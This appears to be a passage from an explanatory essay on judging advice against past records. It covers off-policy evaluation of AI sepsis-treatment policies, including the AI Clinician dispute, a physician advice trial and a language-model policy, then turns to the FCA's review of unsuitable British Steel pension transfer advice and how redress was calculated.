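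Some researchers use a simpler check, which was also part of the evidence for the AI Clinician. They measure how mortality varies with the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the AI recommended. In the AI Clinician's test data, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendation. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own learned policy, but also for policies that recommended random treatment or no treatment at all. For vasopressors, the three policies' mortality curves were indistinguishable.

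Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. Most recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses patients received, so the difference between the dose a patient received and the recommended dose was almost equal to the dose received. A low death rate among patients whose doses matched the recommendation therefore mainly shows that less sick patients need less of the drug.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

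In most of the 500 versions of the model built for the original article, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors, and this result started a public argument. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to the article's chart of the result as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the scoring. They argued that difficult cases drop out of the AI's score. If the AI acts differently from the doctors when a patient is dying, that patient gets almost no weight in the AI's score, while the doctors' score includes the death.

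They also objected to the four-hour periods. Vasopressors work almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to the drug and recover within one period. The summary of that period may then show normal pressure and a dose of vasopressor, and an AI could learn from this that patients with normal pressure need the drug.

Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system using one-hour periods and records from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. Their version also scored higher than the doctors. But it advised no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours.

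The system's developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the score for giving no drugs was misleading, because it counts only the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI's score had the same fault. If it did, they argued, the AI would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommended vasopressors more often than the doctors gave them. They also pointed out that the rebuilt system used different patients and a different model, and that one selected case proves little. That patient's doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with little change in the dose, so the record may have been missing some circumstances.

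They conceded that four-hour time periods were "quite coarse" and called them a compromise with the available data. They defended using survival alone as the goal by pointing to trials in which aiming for a higher blood pressure did not reduce deaths. They also stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, far from ready for use on patients.

The reply shows that the AI didn't simply learn to withhold drugs, but it is less convincing about the evaluation. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that when the AI and the doctors disagree, the records allow little inference about who was right. That describes the method fairly, but those are the cases in which advice could make a difference.

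As evidence of overlap, they also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the AI's treatment for more than 5% of patients. This keeps the AI away from treatments that nobody uses, but 5% is a low share for judging its advice from old records. At 5%, a record that matches the AI's choice gets a weight of about 20 for one decision and 8,000 for three in a row, and few records match three times.

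### A better score overall, but not in complex cases

A more recent study, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), checked an AI's advice against old records and then tested it on physicians. The model finds the 100 most similar cases in the records and groups them by the treatment they received. It then recommends whichever of 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors had the lowest death rate.

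They applied weighted importance sampling to the records of 6,928 patients not used to train the model. Survival counted as +15 and death as −15, with small adjustments for changes in the severity of illness. The AI's policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval from 1.22 to 4.61). If the whole gap came from deaths, the AI's policy would lead to roughly ten fewer deaths per 100 patients, which again seems a lot to expect from changes in fluids and vasopressors.

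The result was different for complex cases, which the researchers defined in four ways:

| Type of complex case | Patients | AI's score minus doctors' | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible treatments differ widely | 2,767 | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Abnormal values in many organ systems | 1,465 | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |
| Many plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
| High severity of illness | 1,819 | +2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |

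The AI scored below the doctors in three of the four groups, but chance could explain each of those gaps. The AI led the doctors among the remaining patients, and its drop from that lead was statistically significant in the first two groups. So there is good evidence that the AI's advantage shrinks in some complex cases, but not that it does worse than doctors there. Severity alone made practically no difference to its advantage.

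This matters because doctors want advice most when a case is complex. In simple cases, they can follow existing guidelines, and an AI that agrees with the guidelines adds little.

### Physicians who improved on poor advice

In late 2025, Sivaraman and colleagues then tested what physicians do with the advice. They gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex cases each, written up from real patients' records, with 14 to 16 treatments to choose from per case. Five sepsis specialists had already rated every option from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the AI's output. A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

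Each physician saw one randomly assigned type of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. They had no advice for one randomly chosen case.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | If physicians always followed the advice (simulated) | Comparison with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | p = 0.077 |
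| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | p = 0.98 |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | p = 0.74 |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation made optimal decisions in 56.3% of cases. Sivaraman and colleagues simulated that always accepting the recommendation would have produced optimal decisions in 31.8% of cases (95% interval 28.8% to 34.5%). They report no formal test of this difference, but the whole interval is far below 56.3%. The 9-point lead over unaided physicians was not statistically significant. The only significant difference between two groups in the table was between physicians shown a recommended treatment and those shown options to avoid (p = 0.002). That difference was barely significant (p = 0.049) in the researchers' planned analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings.

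The trial therefore doesn't establish that the AI helped, but it shows that the quality of advice can differ greatly from the quality of the resulting decisions. An off-policy estimate assumes that the patient gets exactly what the AI recommends, and these physicians often did something else.

Physicians often chose a treatment close to the recommended one. The treatments form a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and Sivaraman and colleagues counted how often physicians chose a square next to the recommended one. When the recommendation was poor, this share rose from 26% without the advice to 39% with it. When the recommendation was good, it fell from 49% to 21%. For poor recommendations, neighbouring treatments were optimal much more often than treatments further away.

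The researchers conclude that physicians adapted weak advice into better plans, probably because a surprising recommendation made them reconsider the case. A few physicians described something similar, and one wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Some of the improved plans were conditional, such as giving some fluid and adding a vasopressor only if the patient didn't respond. The AI couldn't recommend conditional plans because its 12 options didn't include any.

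Another, simpler explanation is that physicians may move slightly towards whatever treatment is recommended, whether the advice is good or bad. In the cases with good advice, nearly half of the unaided physicians already chose a treatment next to the recommended one, so a small shift would bring them to it. In the cases with poor advice, most of them started further away, and the same shift would bring some of them to a treatment next to the recommended one. If that treatment happened to be the best, their choices would improve without their noticing that the advice was poor.

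The experiment had only six cases, and the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, so the analysis can't separate the two explanations. A new experiment could do so by placing some poor recommendations close to the best treatment and others far from it. Physicians who recognise poor advice should do well in both situations, while those who are pulled towards it should do badly when the best treatment lies in the opposite direction.

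The standard of quality is also uncertain. The specialists had to discuss 28 of the 88 treatments because their ratings differed by more than three points. Unlike the Montserrat panel's ratings, their final ratings gave no extra weight to members with a better record, and nobody could check the ratings against survival.

When people adapt advice, this also causes a problem for studies that record only whether they followed it. A physician who accepts the AI's fluid dose but changes the vasopressor has neither followed nor ignored the advice. The same is true of someone who asks for a trial period after an AI advises them to resign.

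### A language model and 500 records worth two

Large language models could also recommend sepsis treatment, and researchers have tried to score them the same way. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate doctors' choices among 25 treatments. Their system draws eight suggestions from the model, and a second program picks the one with the best predicted outcome.

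On 500 test patients, the system's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the doctors' (95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300), on a scale where death counts as −1 and survival as +1. But the effective sample size was 1.9, and a single patient had about two thirds of the total weight. For the language model without extra training, the effective sample size was 2.1.

The estimate draws on more than two patients, because Pei and colleagues combined the weights with a separate model, trained on thousands of other patients, that predicts outcomes. But weights with so little information can hardly correct that model's errors, and its predictions for treatments that doctors rarely gave are guesses. Some of the results were impossible. Random treatment had an estimated value of −1.50, although the lowest possible value is −1, and one variant of the system scored 1.02.

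Pei and colleagues report these problems openly, and their comparisons show that the cause isn't unique to language models. A conventional program trained only to copy the doctors had an effective sample size of 2.5, because its choices differed slightly from the doctors' at each step and the differences multiplied over the stay.

At a second hospital, in Beijing, the researchers prevented this by blending each policy with the doctors' habits until no small group of patients dominated the weights. They also reduced the decision to five levels of vasopressor. The system's lead was then 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so it may have had no advantage there. Blending makes the score easier to trust, but the score then applies to an AI that mostly does what the doctors would have done. Gottesman and colleagues recommend accepting this limit. Old records can help identify the best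 of the decisions doctors already make, but they can't reveal an excellent treatment nobody has tried.

### Why free-text advice is harder still

Importance sampling requires the probability that the AI would have chosen the treatment the patient received. Pei and colleagues could calculate it because they forced the language model to answer with two digits, one for each drug. A normal reply is a paragraph, which can word the same treatment in many ways. An evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of all those wordings, or ask the model many times and count how often it recommends that treatment.

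Ordinary advice also contains details that make matches with past decisions rarer. Suppose 10,000 records are spread evenly over 25 treatments, so each treatment has 400. If the advice also specifies one of four starting times and one of three conditions for stopping, there are 300 possible instructions, with about 33 records for each. Two such decisions in a row have 90,000 possible combinations, nine times the number of records.

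Personal advice is more varied than sepsis treatment. An AI might tell Lena, the accountant with an offer from a start-up, to ask her employer, the insurance company, for six months' unpaid leave, request the start-up's accounts and accept only if the start-up has enough money for two years. The Danish employment registers show who joined a start-up and what they earned, but not who followed a plan like this one. If an evaluator classified the advice as "accept the offer", thousands of records would match, but this careful plan would get the same score as a reply that told her to resign tomorrow.

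### Simulated patients

If the records contain too few matches, researchers can use them to build a simulator and let the AI treat virtual patients. To check their model, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy. In the simulation, 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% of the real ones. The average length of stay also matched closely.

This is a useful check that the simulator reproduces the data it was built from, but it tests the simulator only under the doctors' way of treating patients. The AI's policy leads to combinations of states and treatments that are rarer in the records, so the simulator has less data on them. The simulator would also reproduce any confounding. If the sickest patients got the most vasopressor for reasons missing from the records, the drug would increase deaths among simulated patients even if it did not harm real ones.

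Gottesman and colleagues found that such a model can be too optimistic. They used one to estimate the value of a policy learned from the same data, on a scale where survival counts as 100 but later outcomes count for less. If every patient had survived and stayed for the usual time, the value would have been about 50. The model's estimate was about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave in less than half the usual time.

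Simulators are more useful for testing the evaluation methods themselves, because their designers know the true result of every policy. Namkoong and colleagues used simulated sepsis patients to check their worst-case limits. Before researchers could rely on a simulator to evaluate medical advice, they would need to show that it can predict the results of randomized trials that weren't used to build it. The trials that compared blood pressure targets would be a good start. A simulator that predicts far fewer deaths with the higher target would fail this test.

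## British Steel pensions: how a regulator judged thousands of individual recommendations

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial advice, needed a way to judge thousands of recommendations that steelworkers leave the British Steel Pension Scheme. Human advisers had made them years earlier, each for one person's retirement. The FCA asked separately whether the advice was suitable when the adviser gave it and whether the client lost money by following it. To estimate the losses, it relied on the scheme's rules, which set out what a member would have received by staying. This makes the missing outcome easier to work out for a guaranteed pension than for the sepsis patients, whose records couldn't show how they would have done under a different treatment.

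### Giving up a guaranteed pension

Members of the scheme had a defined benefit pension, which pays an income for life based on salary and length of service. The income usually rises with inflation to some extent and continues at a lower rate for a surviving spouse. A restructuring in 2017 gave members three options. They could stay in the old scheme, which was about to enter the Pension Protection Fund, a safety net that would typically pay them 10% less. They could join a successor scheme, BSPS2, with smaller inflation increases than the old one. Or they could give up the guaranteed income, take a cash sum and invest it in a personal pension.

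The average cash sum was £374,000, according to the FCA's *Consumer redress scheme for unsuitable advice to transfer out* (2022). About 7,700 members took the cash after receiving advice. They could draw money when they liked and leave the rest to their families, but they risked poor investment returns and outliving their savings. Under FCA guidance in place since 2007, advisers should assume that such a transfer is unsuitable unless they can show that it is in the client's best interests.

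By 2022, only about 10% of the advised members had complained. One said in an FCA survey, "I am not sure if I had bad advice or not." The FCA therefore ordered firms to review advice they gave between May 2016 and March 2018, unless the client opted out, and to pay for any loss caused by unsuitable advice.

### Was the advice suitable?

Firms had to assess each case with a spreadsheet, which the FCA's *BSPS DBAAT Instructions* explain step by step. The assessor first records what the adviser knew in nine areas: basic facts about the client, objectives, attitude to risk, financial knowledge, expected spending, income and assets, the existing pension, the proposed replacement, and the adviser's comparison of the two. The assessor then looks for twelve signs of unsuitable advice. These are some of the main ones:

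| Sign of unsuitable advice | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|
| The client relies on the pension | Could other income and savings cover the client's spending if the investments did badly? |
| The client wants to leave money to family | Would life insurance have done this without a transfer? |
| The client wants to retire early | Could the client have retired early within the pension scheme? |
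| The client prefers a guaranteed income | Does the new arrangement provide one? |
| The adviser's figures don't support a transfer | Could investments the client was willing to hold earn enough to match the old pension? |
| The client may not understand the risks | Did the adviser explain them and correct misunderstandings? |
| The client is under 50 | Why transfer now, with retirement far away? |

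If any sign is present, the spreadsheet suggests that the advice was unsuitable, but the assessor makes the final decision. For example, a transfer could be suitable for a client who relies on the pension but is seriously ill and wants to leave its value to a family that would be better off with the cash.

The assessor must judge the adviser by what was reasonable at the time, considering both what the adviser knew and what the adviser should have found out. An adviser in June 2017 could not have compared the cash with BSPS2, because members did not receive details of it until that October. But the assessor also asks whether the adviser should have waited for those details.

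Before the redress scheme began, the FCA had reviewers examine 302 files from 36 higher-risk firms and 63 from a random sample of the others. After weighting the results to represent all firms and adding 20 earlier files, the FCA estimated that 46% of the transfers followed unsuitable advice (95% interval 39% to 52%). In another 14% of files, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the advice was suitable. For transfers from other pension schemes, even higher-risk firms had given unsuitable advice in only 17% of cases.

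The firms' own reviews gave a similar result. The FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024) reports that firms rated their advice unsuitable in 1,079 cases (49.4%) and suitable in 1,073 (49.1%), with too little information to judge the other 34. The two results are less comparable than they look, because the redress scheme excluded clients of firms that had already failed and people who had already complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Still, firms had a financial reason to approve their own advice, so reviewer hostility can't easily explain why they rated about half of it unsuitable.

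The firm owes nothing if the client would have transferred even with advice that followed the rules. This further test, applied before any payment, separates the effect of the advice from the effect of the transfer.

### What did the client lose?

A firm that had caused a transfer by unsuitable advice then had to compare the pension the client gave up with the pot of money the client now held. The calculation estimates what it would cost to buy a guaranteed income equal to the lost pension:

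loss = cost of replacing the pension − value of the pot

If the pot is worth more than the replacement, the firm pays nothing. The cost depends heavily on interest rates, because money set aside today earns interest until the pensioner needs it. In a simplified form:

cost = P × [1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ] ÷ [r × (1 + r)ᵐ]

Here P is the yearly pension, n the number of years it lasts, m the number of years until it starts, and r the interest rate. The real calculation also accounts for inflation, charges and a spouse's pension.

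Suppose a steelworker gave up £20,000 a year for 25 years, starting in ten years' time, and now has a pot of £300,000. During 2022, according to the FCA, the yield on 15-year British government bonds rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Using those two rates for r gives:

| | Early 2022, r = 1.5% | Late 2022, r = 3.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing the pension | £357,000 | £215,000 |
| Value of the pot | £300,000 | £300,000 |
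| Compensation | £57,000 | none |

The adviser, the client and the advice are the same in both columns. The loss disappears once the interest rate passes about 2.3%. Even if the rise in rates had also shrunk the pension pot, the firm would have owed nothing at the later date unless the pot had fallen by more than 28%.

The loss also depends on other assumptions. If the steelworker would have entered the Pension Protection Fund instead of BSPS2, with a 10% lower pension, his loss in early 2022 would have been £21,000 instead of £57,000. Assuming he draws the pension for 22 years instead of 25 has almost the same effect. When a file held no evidence of what the client would have chosen, the FCA assumed BSPS2, because two thirds of members had chosen it.

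### The published results

In March 2022, the FCA expected that 6% of clients with unsuitable advice would turn out to have no loss. By November it expected 32%. The actual figure, at the end of April 2024, was 70.1%. Earlier reviews of British Steel cases had found losses far more often, as figures from the FCA show:

| Review | Unsuitable advice but no loss | People offered money | Average offer |
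|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts, before the redress scheme | 28% | 119 | £162,000 |
| Compensation fund for clients of failed firms, before the redress scheme | 19% | 1,257 | £55,000 |
| Redress scheme | 70% | 360 | £24,000 |

The averages aren't strictly comparable. The compensation fund pays no more than £85,000 per person, and people with large losses may have come forward first. But the fall fits the worked example, and the FCA also attributes it to a guaranteed income having become cheaper to buy.

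Anyone who graded these advisers by their clients' losses would therefore have failed most of them at the start of 2022 and passed most of them two years later, for the same advice, given in 2018 or earlier. This is worse than outcome bias in a single judge, because even a fair judge using this measure would reach opposite verdicts on the two dates. The suitability test avoids the problem because a steelworker who couldn't afford to lose his pension should not have taken the risk, whether or not changes in interest rates later erased his loss.

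"No loss" is also only a forecast, based on market expectations, that the pot will be large enough to buy the lost income at retirement. A client who stays invested and suffers a crash at 64 could end up with less than the old scheme would have paid.

The losses could have helped check the suitability test, but firms calculated them only for unsuitable advice, so the published results don't show whether these clients lost money more often than clients who received suitable advice. The FCA could find out by running the same calculation, for the same date, on a random sample of the suitable cases. If unsuitable advice led to larger losses on average, that would be evidence that the test identifies risky recommendations, although we could still infer little about any one client.

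### What a file can't show

The reviewers judged the file, and an adviser decides what goes into it. An adviser may have kept poor notes of a good conversation, or written a careful report after pushing a client towards a transfer. To limit the second problem, the FCA does not let assessors assume that advice was sound because the client signed a statement of understanding, and an adviser who wrote that a client wanted "flexibility" must show what the client needed it for. But assessors cannot recover remarks that nobody recorded. The Nigerian study showed a similar weakness, since doctors who read notes reached different verdicts from physicians who had met the patients.

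Missing information can change the overall result. If all the unclear files in the FCA's sample had involved unsuitable advice, the rate would have been 60% instead of 46%. Pensions Age's *Almost half of British Steel pension transfer advice deemed unsuitable* describes an earlier FCA sample with even less certain results, in which 47% of the advice was unsuitable, 21% was suitable and 32% had information gaps. The FCA assumed that half of the unclear cases in its later sample were unsuitable. It also wrote the rules so that most such cases would count against the firm, because failing to collect important facts is a sign of careless advice. This is a reasonable way to enforce a duty to keep records, but it means the rate measures record-keeping as well as advice.

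Reviewers also knew that British Steel was a scandal. They had instructions to ignore hindsight, but experiments on outcome bias suggest that such instructions don't fully work. One test would be to give assessors pairs of invented client files that differ only in the employer's name, with British Steel in one and an unknown employer in the other. If they rejected the British Steel version more often, the scandal would be influencing their judgment.

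### The advisers' objections

Almost two thirds of those who answered the FCA's question about the spreadsheet said it was not an appropriate tool. Many advisers called it biased because it lists signs of unsuitable advice but none of suitable advice. The FCA replied that the law on redress schemes provides for listing examples of failure, that the spreadsheet doesn't add up points, and that the assessor can overrule it.

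The reply is fair but incomplete, because the warning signs aren't independent. Under the FCA's instructions, a client who lacked the knowledge to understand the risks also counts as lacking the necessary attitude to risk, and the adviser's figures then count as failing to support the transfer. A client's lack of knowledge therefore produces at least three warning signs, which an assessor may find harder to overrule than one.

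Advisers also objected to the sign for clients under 50, calling the age arbitrary. The FCA answered that more than half of the clients with unsuitable advice were under 50. That proves little unless we know how old the other clients were. If 60% of all clients who transferred were under 50, younger clients could have received better advice than older ones. The FCA's stronger reasons were that many members couldn't draw their pension before 50 and that younger clients often had no clear plans for retirement.

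Some advisers said that the FCA was judging with hindsight, by applying rules from 2018 to earlier advice and expecting comparisons with a scheme that didn't yet exist. The FCA pointed to guidance in force since 2007 and said that the comparisons it required depended on the date of the advice. This answers the complaint about the rules, but assessors who apply the right rules could still be influenced by what happened later.

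Firms that had arranged fewer than ten transfers also objected that the FCA was punishing them for larger firms' failures. These firms made up 275 of the 352 in the redress scheme, and their estimated rate of unsuitable advice was only about 19%. The FCA replied that 19% was still too high and that a firm would pay only where its own advice was unsuitable. The second point is more important, because the 46% estimate justified setting up the scheme but didn't determine the outcome of any individual case.

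Advisers also asked how 46% could be right when the ombudsman had upheld 98% of British Steel complaints. The FCA explained that people who take a complaint to the ombudsman are not typical clients, and that the ombudsman used a more generous standard. An evaluator who looked only at complaint outcomes would have concluded that almost all the advice was bad.

### The steelworkers' objections

Steelworkers objected mainly to the second test. In September 2022, the law firm Hausfeld challenged the calculations on behalf of 324 steelworkers in *Calculating redress for British Steel Pension Scheme (“BSPS”) members* and raised the possibility of going to court. After the results came out, a redress specialist quoted in Pensions Age's *Former BSPS members left 'disappointed' as FCA redress scheme pays out £8.7m* criticised the "glaring disparity" between people assessed early and those assessed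 late.

Some respondents to the FCA's consultation asked for one fixed set of economic assumptions for all British Steel cases. The FCA refused, arguing that under up-to-date assumptions each person would get the amount needed to replace the pension at that time, while under fixed ones some people would get too much and others too little.

That is a good answer to what a client needs today, but it doesn't remove the inequality. Suppose two steelworkers have the same pension and the same £300,000 pot as in the example. One receives £57,000 in early 2022 and keeps it in cash. A firm assesses the other's case late that year, and he receives nothing. Both can now afford to replace the pension, but the first has £57,000 more only because his case was assessed sooner.

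The Complaints Commissioner (2026), who handles complaints about Britain's financial regulators, reported on complaints from 189 former members. The Commissioner concluded that the redress scheme had not put steelworkers back where they would have been without the unsuitable advice. In its response, the FCA said that it and its partner bodies had helped more than 6,500 former members. Its stated aim had been to restore their position "as far as possible".

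Returning members to the guaranteed pension would have avoided the dispute over interest rates, because they would have received the income itself instead of its estimated price. The FCA considered this, but the trustees said the pension schemes' rules didn't allow them to readmit anyone. Insurance policies promising the same future income were not readily available either.
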